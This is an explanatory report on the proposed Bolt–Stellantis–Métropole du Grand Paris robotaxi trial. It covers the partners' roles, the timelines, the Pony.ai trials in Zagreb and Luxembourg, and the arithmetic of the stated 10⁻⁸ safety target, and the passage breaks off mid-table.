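# The Bolt and Stellantis plan for autonomous vehicles in Greater Paris from 2028

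## What Bolt, Stellantis and the Greater Paris authority announced

The Greater Paris Autonomous Driving Living Lab is a proposed trial of self-driving passenger vehicles in the north-west of Greater Paris. It was announced on 23 October 2026 by the ride-hailing company Bolt, the carmaker Stellantis and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the public authority that groups Paris and its surrounding municipalities. They plan to start in up to five municipalities in 2028, and hope to reach about 30 and move towards a commercial service by 2030. They have submitted the plan to the European Commission under Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities), an initiative of June 2026 that supports self-driving transport in European cities. No authority has approved a service.

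### The three partners

Bolt is an Estonian company whose app offers rides with drivers and rentals of scooters, electric bikes and cars. In a joint announcement that Stellantis (2026) published in June, Bolt said it operated in more than 50 countries and 850 cities, with over 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers. Its drivers in France work under the legal category VTC, which covers pre-booked private-hire cars. Bolt wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035. A separate unit, Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, handles technical integration, regulatory approvals and partnerships with cities, according to Browning's *Bolt starts self-driving operations in Luxembourg* (2026).

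Stellantis makes cars and vans under 14 brands, including Peugeot, Citroën, Opel, Fiat and Jeep. It is contributing its L4-Ready Platform to the plan, a vehicle base built to accept another company's driving system. At the launch event, Anne-Laure Vincke, who is in charge of innovation at Stellantis, said the company works on the whole vehicle base so that the finished vehicle can accept outside suppliers' technology (Kapela, *Des robotaxis attendus en Île-de-France dès 2028*, 2026).

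The Métropole du Grand Paris covers Paris and 129 other municipalities, with 7.2 million inhabitants. Its legal basis is a law of January 2014, and its president, Patrick Ollier, heads a council of 205 members, according to Métropole du Grand Paris' *Projet européen STEER-NWE* (2026), a council act on the terms of an electric car-sharing trial. Ollier counts more than 70 trials of this kind in ten years. Nathalie Van Schoor, who heads the Métropole's administration, told Kapela that autonomous mobility now seemed mature enough to try out on its territory. A separate body, Île-de-France Mobilités, organises the region's buses, metro and trains.

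### Level 4, robotaxis and supervised driving

The plan concerns vehicles at Level 4 of the 0-to-5 driving automation scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions and brings itself to a safe state without a human taking over. These conditions, called its operational design domain, are the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. A Level 4 vehicle may serve one suburb but not the next, or run in light rain but not in snow. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle that passengers book for individual or shared trips.

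A Level 4 vehicle can still have a person at the wheel. Since late November 2026, Bolt and Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of driving software, have been testing five cars in Luxembourg. Each carries a safety operator, who monitors the system and can intervene. In principle the operator touches nothing, as Kayser reported in *Zu Biissen an Nidderaanwen* (2026). The developers designed the system to drive without human help, and the operator is there while they test whether it can.

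Unlike the vehicles Bolt and Stellantis propose, cars with supervised driver assistance need a human driver. Tesla's system, long known as Full Self-Driving (FSD) and now sold in French as *Tesla Conduite Assistée*, can steer, brake and accelerate through much of a journey. But the person in the driver's seat remains the driver throughout and must watch the road and correct the car at once when it errs. An owner cannot send the car to fetch a passenger, or sleep on the way home.

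The two are easy to confuse because Tesla's system has been in the French news for months. In July 2026 the transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused it as too risky. About six weeks later he spoke with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and announced road tests, as San Vicente reported in *Tesla FSD* (2026). In November Italy became the first large EU country to authorise the system, while France still refused, according to Loupia (2026), in *L'Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen*. On 4 December Tabarot said that France would vote in favour when the EU's member states decide on 15 December. Baut (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, attributed the reversal to the road tests and to guarantees from Tesla.

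The outcome of that vote is uncertain. Twelve EU countries have already accepted the system, but the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, asked governments on 1 December to refuse it. Its complaints included speeding and an approval process held behind closed doors. In Brussels, the system exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in 30 km/h zones, San Vicente reported in *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026). If the vote passes, Tesla may offer the system in France and will choose when to activate it and on which cars, according to Loupia in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (2026). Approval would not let a vehicle carry passengers in Greater Paris without a driver. France's new position is also not much of a guide to how it will treat driverless vehicles, because regulators who accept Tesla's system are relying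 on an attentive human as the backup.

### What the partners propose to do

The fullest account of the plan is the partners' joint press release, WebWire's *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis, together, aim to bring autonomous …* (2026), which describes two phases. The first, from 2028, would be an experimentation, the French term for a time-limited trial on public roads under a special authorisation. It would cover up to five municipalities in the north-west of the metropolis. In the second phase, the partners would assess the conditions for a wider deployment. They eventually aim to operate commercially.

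The partners have four uses in mind for the vehicles: the "first and last mile" between a station and a passenger's home or workplace, access to employment areas, travel outside peak hours, and major events. Kapela adds the mobility of older people. The partners see gaps in the metropolitan network in all these areas, even as new lines open, and present the vehicles as a complement to public transport.

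The Métropole would coordinate the project with local authorities, provide the framework for the trial, identify the uses worth testing and oversee the evaluation. Bolt would lead the planning and combine the driving technology, the vehicles and its booking platform into one service. Stellantis would engineer and provide the vehicles. All three would work with the participating municipalities to choose routes and obtain approvals. The partners name Pony.ai as a "potential provider" of the driving system.

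The evaluation has five subjects:

- operational safety
- service quality and acceptance by users
- effects on mobility, and integration with public transport
- social and environmental effects
- the economic and operational conditions for any later deployment

The partners promise an independent evaluation of the first deployment, with results that will inform any expansion. They do not name an evaluator, and the Métropole, which would oversee the work, is itself a partner in the project. The evaluation's independence will depend on whom the Métropole appoints and how much raw data the evaluator can see. So far the partners have mentioned only "aggregated operational data". Stellantis has named one safety threshold. According to Kapela, Vincke said at the launch that deployment would require an error rate of 10⁻⁸, explained as 100 million hours without any incident.

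### How firm each element is

The WebWire release is worded more cautiously than the headlines, which could make 2028 and 2030 look like launch dates. It uses firmer verbs for some elements of the plan than for others, and the table lists the elements roughly from the firmest to the loosest.

| Element | Standing in October 2026 | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Application to ADACities | Submitted | The European Commission's response |
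| Trial in up to five municipalities from 2028 | Planned | Routes, approvals and willing municipalities |
| Roles of the three partners | Stated as what each "will" do | The trial going ahead |
| Independent evaluation of the first phase | Stated as what "will" happen | The choice of an evaluator |
| Pony.ai as supplier of the driving system | "Potential" | A final choice of supplier |
| About 30 municipalities by 2030 | "Ambition" | The findings of the first phase |
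| Commercial operation by 2030 | "Ambition of moving towards" it | The findings of the first phase and further approvals |
| Names of the municipalities, fares, funding, hours of service | Not given | – |

Only the first row describes something the partners have already done. The second is a plan for trials in "up to five" municipalities, which a trial in just one would satisfy. The 2030 targets commit the partners to even less. They hope to be *moving towards* commercial operation by then, which could be true before they have carried a single paying passenger. The release gives the number of municipalities as "beyond 30" in its subheading and "around 30" in its body. "Around 30" is the safer figure to use, and is less than a quarter of the Métropole's 130 municipalities.

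The partners also require all services to meet the applicable rules on safety and data protection. Bolt added its own condition at the launch. Charlotte Eisner, who leads its commercial partnerships for autonomous vehicles, told Kapela that the company was ready to pay for a first fleet of up to 33 vehicles but needed a clear path to large-scale commercial operation to go further.

The details missing from the last row are needed to assess the service. Without the names of the municipalities, nobody outside the project can judge how hard the streets would be for a driving system, or which stations and business districts the service could reach. The operating hours matter because one stated purpose is to serve off-peak travel, which a trial limited to weekday afternoons could not test. Fares and funding will determine whether the service is more like a taxi or a subsidised bus.

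### From the memorandum to the Paris plan

Bolt and Stellantis made the partnership behind the plan public on 9 December 2025, less than a year before announcing the plan itself. They had signed a memorandum of understanding to "jointly explore" Level 4 vehicles for commercial use across Europe. The Stellantis (2025) text covers two vehicle bases: a medium-sized van called the eK0 and a small-car platform called STLA Small. Stellantis marketed these bases as "AV-Ready" at the time, but by June 2026 it called them "L4-Ready".

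The memorandum is explicitly non-binding. Roles, commercial terms and any deployment would depend on separate definitive agreements, regulatory approvals and agreed technical conditions. The memorandum includes trials in European countries from 2026 and an "initial production target in 2029".

Bolt narrowly met the first date. In June 2026 Bolt, Stellantis and Pony.ai announced a test programme in Luxembourg, and the cars began running there in late November. It is less clear whether Stellantis met that date. Under the June announcement, Stellantis was to contribute a medium-sized van on its own platform. But AtmoGreen Studio's *Robotaxis au Luxembourg*, from a small environmental news site, identifies the five cars now on the road as electric SUVs from the Chinese brand Arcfox. If that is right, the vehicle intended for Paris has not yet appeared in the partners' only joint trial.

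The production date matters more for Paris. The partners gave no new one in their October timetable. If production still starts in 2029, the vehicles used in 2028 would be prototypes or part of a pilot fleet. That fits the memorandum, in which the companies describe moving from prototypes and pilot fleets to industrial scale. A few dozen such vehicles could be enough for a trial in five municipalities. The 2030 ambition is tighter, because a production start during 2029 would leave the partners between one and two years to build a larger fleet, get it approved and deploy it across some 30 municipalities by the end of 2030. A one-year delay at the factory would use up most of that time.

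### Errors in the coverage

Several reports of the announcement contain mistakes, some of which give a wrong impression of the plan. Boursorama's *Stellantis, Bolt et Grand Paris veulent lancer des services de mobilité autonome* (2026), a news-agency report published the same day, names the right partner in its headline, but its text names the Île-de-France region instead of the Métropole. The region is a separate and larger authority, so readers may conclude that the whole region backs the plan, though nothing in the announcement indicates this. The report also places the programme in "the French capital", but the partners mention only the north-west of Greater Paris and do not say whether that includes any part of the city of Paris.

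The preview text for Loupia's *Bolt et Stellantis préparent des véhicules autonomes dans le Grand Paris* (2026) also mistakenly pairs Stellantis with WeRide, a Chinese self-driving technology company that competes with Pony.ai. WeRide has no role in the announced plan, and the article's summary correctly lists Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole.

In the text they agreed on, the three partners describe Pony.ai as a candidate to supply the software. Kapela counts the company as a fourth member of the alliance and writes that it will supply the software. That may prove correct, since Pony.ai is already Bolt's partner in Luxembourg and Stellantis had earlier announced a collaboration with it, centred on light commercial vehicles, that might extend to carrying people. The partners' wording is also slightly inconsistent, because they specify the Nvidia computing and safety systems on which the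 technology "will" run, as though they had already chosen a provider. Until they announce a contract, "potential provider" is the accurate description of Pony.ai.

Two other projects from the same weeks are also easy to confuse with this one. At the same event, Stellantis presented a separate partnership with Nvidia, Uber and the British software developer Wayve for autonomous vehicles in France. The taxi company G7, the town of Clichy and the vehicle maker Milla are preparing their own European application, as Olivier reported in *Clichy veut des robotaxis* (2026). Clichy lies just north-west of Paris, in the part of the metropolis where Bolt and Stellantis want to begin, but its bid with G7 is not evidence that it is one of their five municipalities.

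## The driverless vehicle: who supplies which part, and its record elsewhere

A driverless car in Greater Paris would combine parts from at least four companies. Stellantis would build the vehicle and Bolt would take the bookings. Pony.ai would probably supply the automated driving system (the sensors, computers and software that drive the car), which would run on technology from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The fullest European evidence about the driving system comes from Zagreb, where Pony.ai works with Uber and the Croatian company Verne.

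### One trip, from booking to drop-off

The partners have assigned roles but have not described what a trip would involve. Level 4 systems from different developers work in broadly similar ways, so a trip would probably go something like this.

When a passenger orders a ride home from a suburban station at 11 p.m., Bolt's software mainly has to find a nearby human driver who will accept the fare. For a driverless car, it must also check that the pick-up point, the destination, every road between them, the hour and the weather all fall within the operational design domain. If the system cannot drive in heavy rain and a storm is coming, Bolt has to send a VTC driver or turn the request down. Bolt also has to choose a place where the car can stop legally, because there is no driver to find one on arrival.

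Bolt sends the car a destination, and the driving system works out how to get there. Its cameras pick up colours, signs and traffic lights, its radar measures speed, and its lidar measures distance with laser pulses. The perception software combines these signals into a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. It also compares the street with a detailed map to locate the car. The prediction software estimates where each object could go in the next few seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait or step out, so the software assigns a probability to each.

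The planning software compares possible paths and speeds, and picks one that keeps clear of other people's likely movements, follows the traffic rules and gives a smooth ride. Control software turns that path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. The whole cycle repeats many times a second. Some developers now train a single neural network to do several of these jobs together. In its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), Pony.ai describes training its software by reinforcement learning in simulation. The software runs through similar traffic situations repeatedly, and the training adjusts its choices according to the results.

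If a removal lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the car stops because its software's rules forbid crossing the line. It contacts remote assistance, the staff outside the vehicle who can advise it or authorise a manoeuvre. An assistant looks at the camera images and approves a path around the lorry. The driving system follows that path and still brakes for oncoming traffic.

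The remote assistant does not steer the car. With a half-second delay on the mobile network, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 m before a remote driver's command arrived. The delay also makes remote assistance useless as an emergency backup, so the car has to react by itself if a child runs into the road. The partners have not said who would employ the assistants in Greater Paris, or how many cars each would look after. That number matters most when many cars need help at once, such as when roadworks close a main road.

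If the storm arrives early, while the passenger is still in the car, the system has to stop driving before conditions exceed its limits. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. With enough warning, the car pulls into a parking bay, turns on its hazard lights and signals Bolt to send a replacement. With less time it may stop at the roadside, and after a serious fault it may have to stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane is risky because the passenger may step out into traffic and an ambulance may get stuck behind the car. An evaluator would therefore want to know how often the cars stopped and where, even if nobody was hurt.

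At the destination, the car must check for approaching cyclists before it lets the passenger open a door, and confirm that the door has closed before it leaves. In Zagreb's driverless cars, passengers manage the ride on a touchscreen, and a large display has replaced the front passenger seat, according to the electric-vehicle news site EVwire. The Paris partners hope their passengers will include older people, some of whom will miss having a driver to lift a suitcase or offer an arm when they arrive.

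### What makes a vehicle "L4-Ready"

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the safety system. If the power steering fails, the driver pulls harder on the wheel, and if the brakes feel weak, the driver presses harder and heads for the side of the road. A Level 4 vehicle needs machinery to do this, so its steering, brakes and electrical supply each need a backup that works if the main unit fails. Engineers call this design *fail-operational* because it keeps working after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe stop. Many machines can safely switch off when something fails, but switching off a moving car's systems would leave it without control.

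The backup must also be independent. Two brake units are of little use if both draw power from the same cable and that cable breaks.

The vehicle also needs rigid sensor mounts, because a lidar that shifts by a degree will misplace an object 50 m away by almost a metre. The sensors need power, data cables and a way to clear off rain and dirt. Finally, the driving system needs an interface to the vehicle with a fixed set of commands and replies. The software sends commands for a steering angle or braking rate, and the vehicle reports what it has done and, after a fault, what it can still do.

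Stellantis has said more about which vehicles it will adapt for its L4-Ready Platform than about how. The van version uses the K0 base, which also underlies the Citroën Dispatch, Peugeot Expert, Fiat Scudo and Vauxhall Vivaro, according to Van Reviewer's *Stellantis teams with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn on new robotaxi push* (2025). In their original agreement, Stellantis and Pony.ai planned to use the battery-electric version, starting with the Peugeot e-Traveller, a passenger model, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Using a van already on sale helps because garages know it and spare parts exist.

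In announcing the Luxembourg programme, Stellantis described its vehicle only as "a midsize van based on its L4-Ready Platform". It did not give:

- the number of seats, or whether a wheelchair user could board
- the electric range or maximum speed in driverless use
- the number and position of the sensors
- the design of the backup steering, brakes and power supply
- the braking performance that remains after a fault
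- the division of responsibility at the control interface

The partners' October release on Greater Paris does not fill these gaps or mention a van. Stellantis will provide vehicles built on its "L4-Ready Platforms", in the plural. The midsize van is the most likely candidate because Stellantis and Pony.ai have planned around it, but a small car is also possible. Stellantis is also preparing a newer platform called STLA One, due in 2027, that can accommodate driverless vehicles, according to Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms*. The choice of vehicle would affect the service, since a van could carry several passengers on a shared trip from a station, while a small car would be easier to park and cheaper to run for one person.

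### How Pony.ai's and Nvidia's technology would fit together

Pony.ai calls its current equipment the seventh generation, or Gen-7. It built the central computer itself around Nvidia's DRIVE AGX hardware and runs it on DriveOS, a safety-certified Nvidia operating system. The sensors cover 360 degrees around the car, and the system has several layers of backup, according to *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), the two companies' release on their September launch.

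For Greater Paris, the partners specify two more Nvidia products, Hyperion and Halos. Hyperion is a standard set of computers and sensors. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, a carmaker can combine it with Nvidia's own driving software, Alpamayo, or with other software. In the Paris vehicle, Pony.ai's software would do the driving in place of Alpamayo. Hyperion overlaps with Pony.ai's own computer and sensor layout, and the partners have not explained how much of the Gen-7 hardware would stay. If Pony.ai changes its sensors to suit Hyperion or the shape of a van, it will need to retest its perception software with the new sensor views.

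Halos Safe, a new part of Nvidia's wider Halos safety system, links simulation, laboratory tests of real components, road trials and monitoring of cars in service. Potter reports that Nvidia wants regulators to be able to trace each safety claim to particular tests. This could help where several companies have to prove that their parts work together. But a developer still has to supply the tests, and a braking test on a Chinese SUV doesn't show how well a Peugeot van brakes.

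Pony.ai has fitted its system to different cars before. It developed Gen-7 models with BAIC, GAC and Toyota, and all three models now run in driverless commercial service in China. A Stellantis van would be a further adaptation, and there is no public operating record for it.

None of the partners depends entirely on the others. Bolt plans to put at least 25,000 Level 4 cars on European roads, built by the American carmaker Lucid and running Nvidia's Alpamayo software. *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Stellantis signed a non-binding agreement in June 2026 to explore robotaxis with Wayve and Uber, Bolt's larger rival. Pony.ai also works with Uber. A standard interface makes it easier to change partners and protects the Paris project if one supplier drops out. Each new combination still needs its own engineering and testing,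 so replacing Pony.ai in 2027 could easily delay a trial due in 2028.

### A brake fault during a turn

The weak point of a divided design is most visible when one company's part fails during a manoeuvre that another company's software controls. For example, a driverless van might turn left across oncoming traffic at 25 km/h after Pony.ai's software calculates that the gap is wide enough. The van's main brake unit, from Stellantis or one of its suppliers, could then fail as the van enters the opposite lane with a car approaching.

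The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the rate of deceleration. At 25 km/h, or about 7 metres per second, a van that can brake at 6 m/s² stops in 4 m. If the backup unit brakes at only half that rate, the van needs 8 m. If the backup also takes half a second to engage, the van travels another 3.5 m first and stops after 11.5 m, instead of the 4 m used by the planning software. These figures are illustrative because Stellantis has published none for its van, but they show how a fault that leaves the van with working brakes could still put it in the path of another car.

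Braking may also be the wrong response. A van that has barely begun to turn should stop, but one already halfway across should probably keep going and stop on the far side. Choosing well requires data from two systems within a fraction of a second. The brake controller can measure the loss of pressure but has no data about the approaching car. Pony.ai's software tracks the car but depends on the brake controller to report the fault.

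The companies could get this wrong in several ways, even if each had built its own part well. The vehicle might send a general brake warning that didn't include how much braking force remained, and the software would keep planning with the old figure. Or both systems might react at once, with the brake controller forcing an emergency stop while the driving software tried to clear the junction. The van would then stop across the oncoming lane. To prevent that, the companies have to agree beforehand which system has priority after each type of fault.

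Shared causes of failure are harder to find. A single electrical failure could disable the main brake and restart the driving computer, even though Stellantis had tested its brakes against power loss and Pony.ai had tested its computer. Software updates are another risk, because two changes can each pass their own tests but together leave too little room. This could happen if Pony.ai trains its system to accept slightly tighter gaps and a supplier changes how quickly the backup brake engages. The remedy is to retest the complete vehicle after any important change, including by deliberately disabling its brakes during a turn on a closed track.

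If a vehicle has a fault, someone has to decide whether the rest of the fleet should keep running. Stellantis would have the brake data, Pony.ai would have the driving records, and Bolt could stop sending cars to passengers. The October release does not clearly separate their roles, since it gives integration work to both Stellantis and Bolt. The partners have not said publicly which company is responsible for proving that the van and the driving system work safely together.

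Carmakers have decades of experience combining brakes, steering and electronics from outside suppliers and testing the finished car as a whole. Dividing the work also has a good argument behind it, because Stellantis would need many years to match Pony.ai's driving experience, and Pony.ai would struggle to build a van factory in Europe. But a robotaxi has no driver to cope when the parts do not work together, unlike the conventional cars on which carmakers gained their experience.

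### The Luxembourg trial

Luxembourg was meant to be the test site for this combination. When Stellantis and Pony.ai signed their non-binding agreement in autumn 2025, they planned to put Peugeot e-Traveller test vehicles on roads there "in the coming months" and to expand gradually to other European cities from 2026. In June 2026, joined by Bolt, they announced a programme to test the safety, performance and regulatory readiness of Gen-7 vehicles in local traffic, along with booking, fleet operations and coordination with regulators.

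The five cars have been running since late November in Bissen and Niederanven, two small communes, under a scientific permit from the Ministry of Mobility and Public Works, Browning reported. The public cannot book rides, and a passenger service would need a further phase. According to Kayser, the test will last a year and should adapt the cars to European traffic. Kayser also lists Stellantis among the companies behind the test.

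If AtmoGreen Studio is right that all five vehicles in the Luxembourg trial are Arcfox SUVs, the trial can test how well Pony.ai's software handles European junctions and how well Bolt manages a small fleet. It would leave untested the response time of the Stellantis van's backup brakes and the van's control interface, neither of which has a public record. Stellantis would have to test them elsewhere or bring the van to Luxembourg during 2027.

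The timetable is tight. The partners aim for "driverless readiness" by the end of the test programme. A year-long test would end in late November 2027, only weeks before 2028, the year they want to begin in Greater Paris. The test also involves only five cars in two small communes, where driving is easier than in the suburbs of Paris, with their delivery vans, motorcycles and crowded crossings. France's priority-to-the-right rule, which applies at junctions without signs, will need careful testing too.

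### Pony.ai's record in Zagreb and China

Pony.ai's most advanced European deployment is in Zagreb. On 8 April 2026, the company and Verne opened a paid service there that anyone could book through Verne's app. It ran daily from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. over about 90 km² of the wider city centre, including the airport, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). The companies called it Europe's first commercial robotaxi service, but it was not yet driverless, as a trained operator rode in every car. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) reported that the companies wanted to remove the operators as soon as possible, subject to approval. Uber began offering the rides in August, still with an operator on board, according to Popa's *Uber launches its first European robotaxi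 rides in Zagreb* (2026).

On 10 September, Pony.ai and Verne announced rides with nobody in the driver's seat on a 22 km route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. They describe these as test rides for invited passengers. In *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (2026), Popa writes that passengers book through the Uber app, which could suggest that any Uber customer can get a ride. In its results of 18 November, Pony.ai still described the rides as a trial for invited passengers.

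The division of work in Zagreb is similar to the one proposed for Greater Paris, but the vehicle and the local partners are different.

| Part | Zagreb | Luxembourg | Greater Paris plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Pony.ai, Gen-7 | Pony.ai, Gen-7 | Pony.ai as "potential provider" |
| Vehicle | Arcfox Alpha T5 | Arcfox SUV, according to AtmoGreen Studio | Stellantis L4-Ready vehicle |
| Booking | Verne and Uber apps | No public rides | Bolt app |
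| Daily operations | Verne | Five-car test under Bolt's programme | Bolt leads service integration; details not given |
| Person in the car | Operator on the paid service; none on the invited test rides | Safety operator | Not stated |

By September, the Zagreb fleet had covered more than 200,000 km and completed several thousand customer rides, with an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5. Pony.ai gave the same "more than 200,000" for the period to 31 October, so the figures do not show how much the service grew in the autumn. They do suggest that it is small, since 200,000 km over the five months to September is about 1,300 km a day, which nine cars could cover by driving 150 km each. The companies did not give the fleet's size in either launch release.

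The number of rides also suggests that the cars spent much of their time without customers. If there were 5,000 rides, for example, the fleet drove 40 km per ride, almost twice the length of the whole airport route. Test drives and empty trips to collect passengers could account for the difference. This is normal for a new service, but it makes total distance a poor measure of how many people use it.

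Pony.ai and Verne reported no incident figures in their releases on the April and September launches. To judge the service, an outside reader would need the number of collisions, operator takeovers, calls to remote assistance and stops that blocked traffic. The passenger rating cannot replace these figures, because a passenger may enjoy a ride without noticing that the car passed too close to a cyclist.

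The record in China is far larger. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year. It runs driverless commercial services in four major cities, and its connected service area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 km². Worldwide, its vehicles have driven more than 100 million km autonomously, over 40 million of them without anyone at the wheel. The distance covered in Zagreb is about 0.2% of the worldwide total, and most of it was driven with an operator on board.

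Insurance premiums are a rough outside check on this record. Pony.ai reported that the premium for a Gen-7 car fell by 19% at its latest renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, down from about half in 2025. Insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, so their prices are some evidence of it, although a large customer can also negotiate a discount. The premiums reflect roads, claims and courts in China, and an insurer in France would start with much less information.

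These Chinese results are good evidence that Pony.ai can run a large driverless service, but weaker evidence about how soon it could run one near Paris, where the van, road signs, driving habits and rules would all be new to the system.

### Announced dates and actual dates

Robotaxi companies usually reach a driverless paid service in stages, although the order can vary:

1. People drive the cars to collect data and map the streets.
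2. The system drives with a safety operator and no passengers.
3. The system carries passengers, who may pay, with an operator on board.
4. The operator leaves, and invited passengers ride on a few routes.
5. Anyone in the service area can book and pay for a driverless ride.

Companies can announce a "launch" at almost any of these stages. Luxembourg is at stage 2. In Zagreb, the paid service is at stage 3 and the driverless tests are at stage 4. Pony.ai has reached stage 5 only in China.

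| City | What the companies first announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | A driverless service in two-seat cars in 2026 | Paid rides with operators from April 2026, in Arcfox SUVs; driverless rides for invited passengers from September |
| Luxembourg | Peugeot e-Traveller tests within months of autumn 2025 | Tests of five cars from late November 2026, reportedly Arcfox SUVs |
| Madrid | Data collection by Bolt and Lucid in 2027, if regulators agree | Not yet due |

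Verne opened its service on time in 2026 by using a Chinese SUV with an operator at the front. The plan that the Croatian carmaker Mate Rimac presented in June 2024 was for a purpose-built two-seat hatchback with no driver, ANSA (2024) reported. Verne carried its first invited passengers without an operator five months after the service opened. In Luxembourg, the companies missed their original date and then apparently changed the vehicle as well.

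Stellantis has agreed to supply vehicles for robotaxi trials with Wayve and Uber. Autocar reported that the trials were due to start in 2026 in ten cities, including London. In November, Pony.ai was still preparing its own deployment in London, though it had begun road tests in Manchester.

Bolt's plan for Madrid starts with the first step on the list, collecting data. According to Potter, Bolt and Lucid want to do this in 2027 and move on to Germany once the Madrid phase has succeeded. They have set no date for Germany. Bolt would therefore be preparing one driving system in Madrid while testing another in Luxembourg and planning for Greater Paris.

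The Paris partners have not said which of the five stages they expect to reach in 2028. They could meet that date by running a few vans with a safety operator in each and no passengers. They have also not given a date for stage 5, when driverless cars would pick up residents.

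## What the safety target means and how it could be shown

Kapela reported that Vincke described Stellantis's safety target both as an error rate of 10⁻⁸ and as a guarantee of 100 million hours without the slightest incident. The two are not equivalent, and neither means much until Stellantis defines an incident.

### One event in 100 million hours

Vincke gave no unit, but the mention of hours implies a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At that rate, an event would happen once on average in 100 million (10⁸) hours. If events are rare and independent, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours at a rate *λ* is e^(−*λT*). Here *λT* is 1, so the probability is e⁻¹, or about 37%. There is a 63% chance of at least one event and a 26% chance of two or more.

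A system that exactly met the target would therefore probably break the guarantee. To be 95% sure of 100 million hours without an event, Stellantis would need a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, some 20 times lower than the target. Vincke was speaking at a launch and probably used "guarantee" loosely to describe the average.

One car running day and night would take about 11,400 years to reach 100 million hours. The 100,000 autonomous vehicles that Bolt wants by 2035 would reach that total in about three months if each ran 12 hours a day. At Vincke's rate, that fleet would have four or five events a year.

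### What could count as an incident

Read literally, "the slightest incident" includes a scraped bumper, and no known fleet comes close to meeting the target on those terms. Waymo, the American company with the largest published driverless record, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. At an assumed average of 20 km/h, that is one injury crash every 120,000 hours, or about 800 times Vincke's rate.

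The target more plausibly refers to hardware failure. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade these hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, a 2018 paper, gives the hardware target for grade D as 10 FIT, or "failures in time". One FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours, so 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) lists the same limit. The limit applies to random hardware failures that would violate a particular safety goal, such as keeping the brakes working.

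The number is the same as Vincke's, and her phrase, *sécurité de fonctionnement*, is close to the French term for functional safety. She may well have had this target in mind, although she named no standard.

Engineers can show that hardware meets the target by adding up the failure rates of its components, instead of driving for 100 million hours. In the 2018 paper's example, a control unit uses 3 FIT of the allowance, leaving 7 for everything else. According to the paper, automated vehicles need far more powerful computers than ordinary cars, which makes many of the standard's detailed techniques very burdensome or even impossible to apply.

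ISO 26262 covers a brake unit that fails halfway through a left turn, but not a driving system that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow while all its components are working. According to the scope in BSI's *road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*, the standard excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a working system does its job.

Another standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers misjudgements by systems that have not malfunctioned. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light. The cause may be a technical limit or an incomplete specification, and the danger appears only in particular circumstances, which engineers call triggering conditions. Engineers look for these conditions, change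 the design or restrict where the vehicle can drive, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the aim is to shrink the set of dangerous scenarios that nobody has yet identified.

ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the 10 FIT limit. Instead, a developer chooses a principle for accepting risk and derives a number from it (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). One such principle, *globalement au moins équivalent*, requires the new system to be at least as safe overall as what already exists.

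A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless systems, gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. If Vincke's "incident" means a death, her target is ten times stricter.

The number in the footnote is not binding. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, calls it one example and lets manufacturers use injuries, collisions or impact energy instead. The binding requirement is that the overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, which for a robotaxi means a taxi. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.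 For example, a fleet could halve total deaths while killing more cyclists and still look better on a single overall figure.

### Why a road test cannot prove it

A test with no events only rules out rates so high that an event would almost certainly have occurred. For 95% confidence that the rate is below a target *λ*, the probability of seeing no events in *T* hours at that rate must be 5%. Solving e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives *T* = −ln(0.05)/*λ*, or about 3/*λ*. Betschinske and colleagues take the same formula from ISO 21448. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the test needs about 300 million hours without an event.

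If all 33 vehicles in Bolt's proposed first fleet ran 12 hours a day, every day (an illustrative assumption), they would log 144,540 hours a year and need about 2,076 years to reach the required total. Even the 3,500 robotaxis that Pony.ai hopes to have by the end of 2026 would need about 20 years on the same schedule.

| Source | Rate per hour | Event | Event-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for 33 vehicles |
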